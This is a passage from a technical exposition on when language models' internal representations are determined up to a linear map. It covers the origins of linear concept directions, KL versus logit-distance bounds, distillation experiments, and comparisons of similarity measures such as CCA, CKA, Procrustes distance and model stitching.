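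*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same perpendicular directions and polytopes appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so unrelated directions will look perpendicular whether or not they represent concepts. Multiplying by C⁻¹ can strengthen this effect by removing correlations between coordinates. Near-perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the structure of a set of concepts, unless they are closer to perpendicular than directions from randomly chosen words.

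### Why linear properties arise

The all-or-none theorem does not explain why any model has linear properties. Marconato and colleagues note that the difference between the unembeddings of "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could also be parallel to the difference between those of two other meaningless strings. If the log-odds of the two pairs were proportional, every equivalent model would share that parallelism. We still need to explain why models learn proportional log-odds for meaningful pairs.

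*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives such an explanation for a simplified model of language. The model has m hidden concepts, each either 0 or 1, and every combination of values corresponds to a different token. A text fixes some of the concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". The probability of each token depends only on the concepts the text fixes.

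Their first argument uses log-odds. Suppose that whenever a text leaves gender open, the log-odds of the female word against the male word are the same for every such pair of words. Write Δ for the difference g(queen) − g(king) and Δ* for g(woman) − g(man). Then

f(x)·Δ = f(x)·Δ*

for every text x that leaves gender open. In the space that these texts' representations span, the two differences must be equal, and therefore parallel. The condition fits data in which the concepts are independent of one another, so that royalty reveals nothing about gender.

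Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is too strict for real language. It must hold even for texts that rule out both words, where the data give no ratio to match. When concepts depend on one another, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences for one concept lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

Their second argument concerns training. Suppose a text fixes gender as female. The male word then has probability 0, so training keeps pushing the log-odds of the female word upwards. Jiang and colleagues study a simplified version of this process with two fixed vectors, f₁ for a text that fixes gender as female and f₀ for one that fixes it as male. Each word-pair difference Δ contributes

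exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)

to the loss. To lower this loss, Δ needs a large positive inner product with f₁ and a large negative one with f₀. This is a problem of separating two classes, and earlier research showed that gradient descent on such a loss settles on the direction with the widest margin between them. That direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, so the differences for all word pairs end up parallel.

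If training also changes f₁ and f₀, and all the vectors start out perpendicular to each other and equally long, the word-pair differences also become parallel to f₁ − f₀. The same direction then both distinguishes the words and steers from male to female. The predictions alone do not guarantee this alignment, because an invertible A can be chosen that gives an equivalent model without it.

The second argument falls outside the identifiability theory because no optimum exists here and the result depends on the path that gradient descent takes. It could therefore help explain regularities that the theorem does not settle, including the full parallelism that puzzled Marconato and colleagues.

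To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues trained small models on data from random networks of three to seven concepts, with as many dimensions as concepts. The concepts generally depended on one another, so the condition in the first argument did not hold. Still, for a single concept, the average cosine was 0.97 to above 0.99 between unembedding differences and 0.97 to 0.99 between representation differences. The cosines between unembedding differences and representation differences were also 0.97 to 0.99. The pattern persisted when they left out some of the contexts and when they used Adam, another training algorithm.

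Jiang and colleagues then examined the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They took matching sentences in two languages from a collection of translated books, averaged the differences between their representations, and compared the result with average word-pair differences for 27 concepts. The difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with the difference between French and Spanish words than with the differences for unrelated concepts. The cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations, which the researchers attribute partly to the complexity of language and partly to concepts that may need more than one dimension.

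The simulations are good evidence that training on such data produces linear structure, but their data contain only binary concepts, with one token for every combination. The proofs about gradient descent cover only a small part of the training problem. The result for LLaMA-2 is harder to interpret because the cosine compares a difference between representations with a difference between unembeddings. Yao and colleagues' later analysis makes clear that these two kinds of vector change differently under A, so their alignment is evidence about how LLaMA-2 was initialised and trained and does not follow from its predictions.

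Jiang and colleagues also prove an orthogonality result for unrelated concepts that holds in every equivalent model. If gender and tense are independent, learning the tense from a text should not change the log-odds of "queen" against "king", so the change in the representation must be perpendicular to g(queen) − g(king). Switching to an equivalent model multiplies one of these vectors by A and the other by A⁻ᵀ, so their inner product remains zero. To conclude that the unembedding directions for gender and tense are also perpendicular to each other, Jiang and colleagues need the additional alignment that gradient descent produced in their simplified setting.

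## What survives when models agree only approximately

The identifiability theorem requires two models to make equal predictions, but separately trained networks always differ a little. Nearly equal predictions ensure a nearly linear relationship between the models' representations only if we use a strong enough measure of the difference between predictions, and the measure that training uses is too weak.

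### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions for an input x is

KL = Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ), where the sum runs over all outputs y.

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Each output counts in proportion to its probability, so even a large disagreement about an unlikely output adds little.

Suppose one model gives three outputs the probabilities (0.998, 0.0019, 0.0001) and another gives them (0.998, 0.0001, 0.0019). The KL divergence between them is 0.0018 × log 19, or about 0.005 nats, but the log-odds of output 2 against output 3 change from +2.9 to −2.9.

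If the models differed in this way on every input, a linear map could still relate their representations, because exchanging two coordinates is linear. The trouble starts when the swap happens on some inputs and not on others. Let both models have width 2 and the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each representation simply lists the log-odds of outputs 2 and 3 against output 1:

| | Representation in Model 1 | Representation in Model 2 |
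|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (−6.3, −9.2) | (−6.3, −9.2) |
| Input 2 | (−6.3, −9.2) | (−9.2, −6.3) |
| Input 3 | (−9.2, −6.3) | (−6.3, −9.2) |
| Input 4 | (−9.2, −6.3) | (−9.2, −6.3) |

Both models meet the diversity condition, and their average divergence is only 0.0026 nats. Yet inputs 1 and 2 have the same representation in Model 1 but different ones in Model 2, while inputs 1 and 3 have different representations in Model 1 but the same one in Model 2. So no function, linear or not, maps either model's representations to the other's.

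Making the divergence smaller does not help. If the probabilities are instead (1 − δ, 0.95δ, 0.05δ), and the last two are swapped on the same inputs as before, the average divergence is about 1.3δ. This goes to zero with δ, but the log-odds of output 2 against output 3 are still +2.9 or −2.9. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) proved that this can happen in inner-product models generally, by constructing pairs of models whose divergence is arbitrarily small but whose representations no invertible linear map can bring close together.

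This matters for training because, if Model 1 gave the true probabilities, Model 2's excess loss would equal the divergence, putting it within 0.0026 nats of the best possible loss. Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi (2024) showed that models with similar and nearly optimal losses can have very different representations. Nelson and colleagues also cite Reizinger and others (2024), who showed that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee other properties of interest in language models either.

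To recover a language model's representation f(x) of width 768 from its predictions for a single text x, we need the probabilities of 769 tokens. These probabilities cannot all be above 1/769, or about 0.13%, and after most texts far fewer than 769 tokens are plausible. Much of the information that determines f(x) therefore lies in probabilities that hardly affect the loss.

### A distance that counts every output equally

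In the same 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues proposed a distance based on the variance, across inputs, of differences in log-likelihood. If two models' log-odds differ by the same amount on every input, this variance is zero, and a fixed shift of the representations accounts for the difference. They proved that models close in this distance have similar representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned distributions that were closer in this distance and representations that were more similar.

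Nielsen and colleagues (2026) use a more direct measure, the logit distance D. Let u(x, y) be the logit of output y minus the average logit over all outputs, which removes the constant that the softmax cancels. Then

D² = the average over inputs x of Σ (u(x, y) − u′(x, y))², where the sum runs over all outputs y.

To compare this with the KL divergence, let e(y) be the difference between the two models' logits for y. When the differences are small, the divergence is approximately

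½ Σ p(y | x) (e(y) − ē)², where ē is the average of e weighted by the probabilities.

So the divergence weights each squared error by the output's probability, while D² weights all outputs equally. In the example with four inputs, each swap contributes 17.3 to the sum, so D² is 8.7 even though the average divergence is 0.0026.

A small logit distance always implies a small divergence, since D² is at least twice the KL divergence. The converse needs an assumption. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ on essentially every input, with τ below 1/3, Nielsen and colleagues prove that

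D² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL.

A positive lower bound on the probabilities is equivalent to an upper bound on the lengths of the representations and unembeddings, so it rules out the family of examples in which δ goes to zero.

The bound is too loose to be useful for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a typical error of 0.1 per logit corresponds to D² = 500. To guarantee this when the least likely token has a probability of one in a billion, the divergence must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats. Even if all tokens were equally likely, which gives the largest possible τ, 1/50,000, the divergence would have to be below about 0.00002 nats.

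Nielsen and colleagues show that a better proof could improve the bound's dependence on τ by at most the logarithmic factor. In the family of examples with δ, where the smallest probability is τ = 0.05δ, the ratio of D² to the divergence is about 0.33/τ.

### How the output layer magnifies errors

A small logit distance means that the log-odds nearly agree. To get from there to the representations, we can repeat the proof of the theorem without assuming that the log-odds are equal. Choose a reference output and d others for which L and L′, the matrices of unembedding differences, are invertible. The two models' log-odds are

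ℓ(x) = Lᵀ f(x) and ℓ′(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

As before, let A = L′⁻ᵀ Lᵀ. Then A f(x) = L′⁻ᵀ ℓ(x), and subtracting this from f′(x) = L′⁻ᵀ ℓ′(x) gives

f′(x) − A f(x) = L′⁻ᵀ (ℓ′(x) − ℓ(x)).

The inverse of a matrix can lengthen a vector by at most 1/σ, where σ is the matrix's smallest singular value. Therefore

‖f′(x) − A f(x)‖ ≤ ‖ℓ′(x) − ℓ(x)‖ / σ.

If the log-odds are equal, the right-hand side is zero and we recover the exact theorem. When σ is small, a slight difference in log-odds can correspond to a large difference between representations.

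For example, let L′ have the columns (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which point in almost the same direction. A representation (a, b) then has log-odds a and a + 0.01b. If the two models differ only in the second log-odds, by 0.05, the odds change by about 5% but b changes by 5. σ is about 0.007 in this example, so the bound on the error is about 7.

Whether an error of 5 is serious depends on how much b varies. If b ranges from −500 to 500 across inputs, the error is minor, but if b ranges from −5 to 5, most of its variation may be lost. The predictions do not determine the units of b, since they stay the same if we divide b by 100 in every representation and multiply the matching coordinate of every unembedding by 100. This rescaling would raise σ to 0.62 and shrink the error to 0.05, but b would also vary 100 times less. So we cannot tell from σ alone how well two representations agree.

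The variation in the logits does not depend on such choices. In each model, a weighted sum of the centred logits is a linear function of the representation, because every logit is. If the squared weights add up to 1, the average squared difference between the two models' sums is at most D². So if the sum has variance μ across inputs in the first model, a linear function of f′(x) can predict it and leave at most a fraction D²/μ of that variance unexplained.

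Suppose that D² is 0.5 and that a model of width 2 has two uncorrelated sums of this kind, with variances 100 and 1. The other model's representation then explains at least 99.5% of the variance of the first sum, but is only guaranteed to explain 50% of the variance of the second. Directions with a large effect on the predictions can therefore agree closely while weaker ones do not. Such weak directions may be common, given the earlier evidence that many directions in a language model's output layer barely affect its performance.

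Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a bound on the mean canonical correlation, a measure that equals 1 when the two sets of representations are linear transformations of each other:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ_d),

where μ_d is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the logits, in other words the variance along the weakest of the d directions. They assume that μ_d is positive. The bound follows from the argument above if we average over d uncorrelated sums and treat each as though it were as weak as the weakest, so it can greatly understate the agreement.

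### Comparing representations and unembeddings together

Two models can have a canonical correlation of 1 and still make different predictions. If one model's representations are exactly twice the other's and the unembeddings are the same, the correlation is 1 for both the representations and the unembeddings. But doubling f doubles every logit, which changes the predictions. Linear equivalence requires the unembeddings to change by A⁻ᵀ when the representations change by A, and computing the two correlations separately does not test this.

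Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a dissimilarity that uses the unembeddings to find the map. For every choice of a reference output and d others, they compute the matrix A that the proof of the theorem would give, apply it to one model's representations and measure the squared distance to the other's. They average these squared distances over all inputs and all choices of outputs, then take the square root. The result is zero only if the two models make the same predictions.

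They also prove that

dissimilarity ≤ √(2d / (k − 1)) × D / σ_min,

where k is the number of outputs and σ_min is the smallest singular value found in any of the matrices of unembedding differences. The constant has a simple origin. Each log-odds combines the errors in two logits, and the average squared difference between the errors of two outputs is 2D²/(k − 1). There are d log-odds, which gives 2dD²/(k − 1) before the division by σ_min².

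This result requires every possible choice of outputs to give an invertible matrix of differences, whereas the diversity condition requires only one. With 33 outputs and width 10, there are about two billion choices. If two tokens had identical unembeddings, as might happen to tokens that never occur in the training data, any choice with one as the reference and the other in the comparison set would violate the condition. If the unembeddings were very similar, σ_min would be tiny and the bound would be useless, even though most other sets of tokens might recover the representation well.

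### Probes on a nearly equivalent model

In equivalent models, a linear probe for French or for truthfulness works in one exactly when it works in the other. The logit distance gives an approximate version. Since the differences between unembeddings span the space, we can write the probe's weights as a combination of unembeddings,

w = Σ c(y) g(y), where the sum runs over all outputs y and the coefficients c(y) add up to zero.

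If a probe's weight vector is w = Σ c(y) g(y), its score w·f(x) is the same combination of the model's logits. The corresponding probe for the second model has weight vector w′ = Σ c(y) g′(y). The two probes' scores differ by at most ‖c‖ times the distance between the models' logits for x.

Nielsen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for concepts with any number of values, such as the colour of a bird's crest. If a linear probe on the first model gives the concept's probabilities exactly, then the best linear probe on the second model matches them to within an average KL divergence of ½s²D². Here s measures the size of the coefficients needed to build the first probe from the unembeddings. A concept that lies along a direction with little effect on the predictions needs large coefficients, so its probe has the weakest guarantee.

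### What happens when one network imitates another

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. It tests the theory well because the student can be trained on the teacher's full probabilities and not just sampled outputs. Nielsen and colleagues compared students trained to minimise the KL divergence with students trained to minimise the squared logit distance, using five teachers per dataset and five students per teacher.

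They used a synthetic dataset with two-dimensional inputs, seven labels and representations of width 2; the image dataset CIFAR-100, with 100 classes and width 50; and SUB, a set of generated bird images with 33 classes and width 10. Each dataset has more labels than dimensions, as the theorem requires. The averages on test data were:

| Dataset | Student minimised | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Dissimilarity |
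|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 | 49.5 |
| Synthetic | squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 | 3,100 |
| SUB | squared logit distance | 92% | 0.99 | 1.6 |

The label accuracies barely differ, but the representations differ a great deal. Each image in SUB has one of 33 annotated attributes, and the researchers trained the teachers so that a linear classifier could predict the attribute from the representation. Its accuracy was 92%. On students trained with the logit distance, linear classifiers reached 72%, or 75% when the loss used absolute instead of squared differences. Students trained with the KL divergence named the bird slightly more accurately than their teachers did, but linear classifiers predicted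 the attribute from their representations with only 6% accuracy, when guessing would give 3%. These students had lost almost all linearly readable information about the bird's attributes.

However, the comparison reflects incomplete optimisation as well as the fact that a small divergence permits dissimilar representations. On the synthetic data and SUB, the students trained to minimise KL divergence from the teacher ended with a higher divergence than the students trained on logit distance, so they had not finished minimising their own loss. If they had reached zero divergence on all inputs, their representations would have been linearly equivalent to the teacher's, by the exact theorem.

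The size of the gradients may explain why they fell short. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to a student's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the example where outputs 2 and 3 are swapped, this difference is 0.0018 in absolute value for each. The gradient of the squared logit distance is twice the difference between the logits, or about 5.9, more than 3,000 times as large. Training on the KL divergence would eventually correct the swap, but the gradient driving the correction is very small.

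The logit distance also has a drawback. A teacher's logits for very unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, and a student that matches them will copy the noise along with any useful structure. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and have not yet tested the method on language models. They also note that other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy. The theory shows that a low loss cannot guarantee this similarity, so something else, such as what happens early in training, may help produce it.

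### Near-identifiability of inner layers

Even when two models make exactly the same predictions, their inner layers can differ, because later layers can undo a nonlinear distortion of an inner representation. Nelson and colleagues limit this distortion with an assumption about the later layers. They also relax their definition of identifiability to ε-near-identifiability, which requires the map between two optimal models' representations to be accurate only to within ε. Both models are still exact optima, so ε does not measure training error.

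Their theorem concerns networks whose outputs are identifiable. Suppose that the layers after the inner representation stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L. Two networks with the same outputs must then have nearly the same local distances between their inner vectors, since both sets of distances are close to those between the outputs. If the distances matched exactly, only a rotation, reflection or shift could separate the two representations. When they match approximately, Nelson and colleagues prove near-identifiability up to such a rigid map, with

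ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model.

The square root weakens this guarantee, because even small changes in distance make ε much larger. If the later layers change distances by at most 1%, ε is 0.14cΔ. It rises to 0.46cΔ for changes of up to 10%, and to 1.7cΔ for changes of up to a factor of 2. Nelson and colleagues note that L is difficult to measure in real networks, although several common regularisation methods reduce it.

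They tested the prediction on small autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short vector and reconstruct it with a decoder. Each decoder had three layers with orthogonal weights, which preserve distances, and an activation function that multiplies negative numbers by α. This limits the decoder's distortion to a factor of 1/α³, which is about 1.4 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5. When the distortion was smaller, pairs of autoencoders trained from different initial weights on handwritten digits agreed more closely up to a rigid map.

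Nelson and colleagues also compared pretrained networks. For two training runs of the language model Pythia-160M, the average error was 13.1% of the diameter of the representation space after the best linear map, and 15.0% when they allowed only a rigid map and a change of scale. For two ResNet-18 classifiers, the figures were 17.5% and 20.6%. They consider the linear alignment of the language models excellent, but measuring error against the diameter can make it look small. The diameter is the distance between the two most distant representations, and most pairs are closer together, so an error of 13% of the diameter could be a larger share of a typical distance.

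If two representations match to within ε up to an invertible linear map, applying ICA to each makes their individual coordinates match up to order and sign, with an error of Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the covariance of the representations and on the version of ICA. On Pythia-160M, applying ICA lowered the error only from 21.9% to 20.2%, measured after reordering coordinates and flipping signs. The best rigid map lowered it four times as much.

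### Finite data, unfinished training and small models

Trained networks differ from the theory's ideal for three separate reasons. We can split the error in a network's log-odds into the corresponding parts:

trained − true = (trained − best fit to the sample) + (best fit to the sample − best fit to the population) + (best fit to the population − true).

These terms measure incomplete optimisation, finite data and the limits of the model family, in that order. Each term affects the agreement between two networks differently, because an error they share cancels when we compare them.

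The error from using models that are too small cancels when the two models are compared, unless several approximations to the true distribution are equally good, as in the earlier example of a one-dimensional model for three tokens.

Finite data makes the probabilities of unlikely outputs especially hard to estimate. Suppose we estimate the probabilities 0.0019 and 0.0001 by counting how often two outputs follow the same repeated text. With 10,000 observations, we expect 19 occurrences of one output and 1 of the other, and the standard error of their log-odds is about 1. Reducing that error to 0.1 takes a million observations. A network can do better by pooling evidence from similar texts, but then its estimates depend on which texts it treats as similar. Two networks may share the same sampling error if they are trained on the same sample, but not if they are trained on separate samples.

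Incomplete optimisation usually affects each run differently, because runs start from different weights and see the data in a different order. The distillation experiments come closest to isolating its effect. In the synthetic and SUB experiments, the student had the same architecture and width as the teacher, so it could express the teacher's predictions exactly, and the teacher's probabilities contained no sampling noise. The remaining sources of error were incomplete optimisation and generalisation from training to test inputs. With the KL divergence, these left the mean canonical correlation at 0.58 and 0.42 respectively.

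More data may not bring two networks' representations closer if training still stops before the probabilities of unlikely outputs converge. Training longer on a fixed sample does not solve this when most texts occur only once. The best fit to the sample then gives the observed next token a probability of 1, so the log-odds grow without limit instead of approaching the values that the two networks would share at the population optimum.

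## How to measure agreement up to a linear map

Researchers measure how close two trained networks are to linear equivalence by feeding both the same inputs and comparing their representations. Some standard measures require more than an invertible linear map between the representations, and others require less.

Let X be a table with n rows, where row i is the first network's representation of input i. Let Y be the same table for the second network. Subtracting each column's average removes any constant shift between the networks. If f′(x) = A f(x), then Y = XAᵀ. For any table M, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

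### Linear regression

Regression tests the equation Y = XAᵀ directly. We choose the matrix B that makes ‖Y − XB‖² as small as possible on some of the inputs, then use the other inputs to compute

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖².

R² is 1 if the fitted map reproduces the second representation exactly, and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. For linearly equivalent networks, B = Aᵀ and R² is 1. We need to fit in both directions, because deleting a coordinate is also a linear map, so R² in one direction would be 1 even if the second representation were the first with a coordinate deleted.

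Changing the coordinates of X does not affect R², because B can compensate, but rescaling individual coordinates of Y can. Suppose Y has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and X determines the first exactly but is unrelated to the second. Then R² is 100/101, or about 0.99. If we multiply the second coordinate of Y by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every unembedding in the second network by 10, that network makes the same predictions as before, but R² falls to 0.5.

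### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does not depend on the units of either representation. It finds the weights v and w that give the scores Xv and Yw the highest possible correlation. It then finds the most correlated pair of scores that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until there are d correlations. Their average is the mean canonical correlation. In the example just given, the correlations are 1 and 0, so the mean is 0.5 whatever the units.

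To compute all the correlations at once, we replace X by a table Q_X whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same space as the columns of X, and we construct Q_Y from Y in the same way. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. If each representation spans d dimensions, these correlations all equal 1 exactly when an invertible linear map relates X and Y, as the theorem predicts.

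The mean gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as one that dominates the representation, so noise in minor directions can lower it considerably. Two variants try to correct this:

- SVCCA first reduces each table to its largest principal components, the uncorrelated directions with the most variance. It typically keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance, then applies CCA.
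- PWCCA takes a weighted average of the correlations, giving more weight to the directions that account for more of X.

SVCCA can give linearly equivalent representations a score of zero. Suppose one network represents four inputs as (±10, 0) and (0, ±1), and another represents the same inputs as (±1, 0) and (0, ±10). Dividing the first coordinate by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 turns the first representation into the second. But SVCCA keeps only the coordinate with the larger variance in each representation, which explains 99.01% of the variance, and these two coordinates are uncorrelated. PWCCA avoids this problem because it takes a weighted average of the canonical correlations, which are all 1 when the representations are linearly equivalent.

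### Why the inputs must outnumber the dimensions

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish representations once their width reaches the number of inputs. Suppose the tables X and Y hold two networks' representations of the same n inputs, and each has n linearly independent rows of length d, with d at least n. We can add d − n rows to each table to make invertible d × d matrices X⁺ and Y⁺. The invertible matrix (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ then maps X to Y, so CCA gives the two networks a perfect score even if they have nothing else in common.

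The problem fades only gradually as n grows. If both tables contain independent Gaussian noise and have 768 columns, the expected scores are approximately:

| Inputs used for the fit | R² on the same inputs | Mean squared canonical correlation | R² on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 | −0.008 |

A negative R² means that the fitted map predicts worse than the average does. Computing R² on held-out inputs therefore shows whether a match is due to chance. But if the true relation is noisy and the map is fitted to too few inputs, held-out R² will understate the agreement. Penalising large entries of B reduces this error, though R² then also depends on the units of X.

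### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a measure that still works when the width exceeds the number of inputs. For each network, we compute the inner product of every pair of inputs' representations, which gives the n × n tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables when we read each as one long vector. It equals

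CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave CKA unchanged, but other linear maps can change it. For two representations of equal width, CKA is 1 only if a rotation or reflection, combined with uniform scaling, turns one into the other. Linearly equivalent representations can therefore have a CKA below 1.

For example, let one network represent four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Let a second network stretch the second axis tenfold, so that the last two become (0, 10) and (0, −10). Dividing the second coordinate by 10 undoes the change, so every canonical correlation is 1. For CKA, the three matrices in the formula are diagonal:

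- XᵀX has diagonal entries 2 and 2, so its norm is √8.
- YᵀY has diagonal entries 2 and 200, so its norm is √40,004.
- YᵀX has diagonal entries 2 and 20, so its squared norm is 404.

CKA is therefore 404 / (√8 × √40,004) = 0.71. It can fall much further in higher dimensions. If a representation has 768 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, stretching one of them far enough brings CKA down to nearly 1/√768, or 0.04. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues multiplied artificial representations by random invertible matrices and saw CKA drop to 0, so a low CKA does not refute the theorem.

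The theorem predicts a CKA of 1 when A must be a rotation or reflection. This is the case for CLIP's vectors and for the vectors just before the gain in RMSNorm, provided the representations are varied enough.

A high CKA does not mean that two representations are linearly equivalent either. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA compares the same principal components as CCA but weights each pair by the product of their variances, so the components with the most variance have the most influence on the score. If two networks share a coordinate with variance 100 and have unrelated second coordinates with variance 1, CKA is 0.9999, even though no linear map recovers one network's second coordinate from the other network's representation.

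Kornblith and colleagues consider this weighting an advantage. Gradient descent tends to learn along high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different initial weights develop similar large principal components, so the relative sizes of directions provide information about trained networks. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, an invertible linear map, changes how a network behaves. These are good reasons to study distances, but they concern how training behaves, not what the predictions determine.

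CKA can be well above zero even when two representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that its expected value for unrelated representations grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs. For noise of width 768, it is about 0.43 with 1,000 inputs and 0.07 with 10,000.

### Orthogonal Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations remain after the best rotation or reflection. We divide X and Y by their norms, find the orthogonal matrix Q that brings XQ closest to Y, and compute

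‖Y − XQ‖² = 2 − 2 × (the sum of the singular values of YᵀX).

The Procrustes distance is 0 for a perfect match and at most 2. The numerator of CKA adds the squares of the same singular values, so directions with small singular values count for less in CKA than in the Procrustes distance. A perfect score on either measure requires more than linear equivalence.

The table applies the measures to the three examples above, assuming enough data to rule out chance agreement. Only the first two pairs of representations are linearly equivalent.

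| Measure | Changes that never affect it | Second axis stretched | Long and short axes exchanged | Minor coordinate unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² for predicting Y from X | any invertible linear map of X; rotation and uniform scaling of Y | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible linear map of X or Y | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | rotation and uniform scaling | 1 | 0 | 1 |
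| PWCCA | uniform scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Linear CKA | rotation and uniform scaling | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is best) | rotation and uniform scaling | 0.45 | 1.60 | 0.02 |

### How the measures behave on real networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested each measure on ten convolutional networks trained separately on CIFAR-10. For each layer of one network, they used the measure to find the most similar layer of another. This was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with regression, and at most 15.1% with any version of CCA.

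Chance agreement may explain part of CCA's poor result. The first layers output 16,384 numbers (16 at each of 32 × 32 positions), and the comparison used 50,000 images. With those numbers, even unrelated representations would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.33. CCA did better when Kornblith and colleagues compared translation transformers on 75,804 tokens, identifying the corresponding layer at least 85% of the time.

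Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for two kinds of failure in the language model BERT. In the first test, they compared models trained from different random seeds. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. In the second test, they deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest, until the change exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. They also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of a sentence, which was 80% accurate on the full representation and would be 50% accurate by chance:

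| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeded the distance between seeds | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The deletion test confirms that CKA can overlook small directions that carry useful information. The test with random seeds is harder to interpret, because it is valid only if separately trained models have similar representations, which is what we want to find out. PWCCA may be detecting a real disagreement in the weaker directions. Ding and colleagues found some support for this in 100 copies of one BERT model fine-tuned with different seeds. PWCCA and Procrustes tracked differences in the copies' accuracy on unfamiliar sentences better than CKA did.

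Ding and colleagues recommended the Procrustes distance as the most consistent measure overall, but this recommendation has not held up well for image classifiers. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the tests on two architectures and three datasets. In their test of whether the measures tracked differences in probe accuracy between layers, the rank correlation for Procrustes ranged from 0.99 to not significant.

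CKA is also sensitive to a few unusual inputs. Davari and colleagues proved that if one input's representation moves far enough in one of two otherwise identical tables, CKA falls towards a limit roughly proportional to 1/n, because that input then accounts for nearly all the variance. Moving a whole group of inputs has a similar effect. When they drew 20,000 points from two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other, CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The mean canonical correlation would have stayed at 0.999 or higher, because the move left 999 of the 1,000 dimensions unchanged.

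They also showed that CKA can change almost independently of accuracy. They retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier to keep its outputs while raising the CKA between all its layers, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. They used the same method to produce networks whose layer-by-layer CKA plots resembled a Christmas tree and a sword.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether the later layers of one network can use the representation from another. We freeze both networks, pass each input through the early layers of the first (the sender), apply a simple trainable map S, and pass the result through the remaining layers of the second (the receiver). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

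penalty = lowest loss of the stitched network over all allowed maps S − loss of the receiver on its own.

If the two representations are linearly equivalent and S can be any linear map, setting S = A makes the penalty zero or less. Unlike CKA, the penalty is unaffected by useless information. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, adding 1,000 random coordinates to a representation lowers CKA but doesn't affect stitching, because S can discard them.

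A low penalty doesn't establish linear equivalence, however. Suppose we stitch at the final layer. The logit of output y is then

g′(y)·S f(x) = (Sᵀg′(y))·f(x).

In a ten-class classifier of width 512, the ten unembeddings g′(y) are normally linearly independent, so we can choose S to turn them into any ten vectors. Training S is then equivalent to training a new output layer on the sender's representation, and success shows only that a linear classifier can predict the labels from it. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so S cannot adjust the tokens' unembeddings independently. If the stitched language model reproduced all the receiver's probabilities, and the receiver met the diversity condition, S f(x) would equal f′(x). But a small penalty does not guarantee this, for the same reason a small KL divergence does not.

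In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched together networks that had learned to use different information. They gave each handwritten digit a background colour that identified it, then trained one network to classify by colour and another by shape. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, the result was more accurate than the shape network alone, whichever layer they used.

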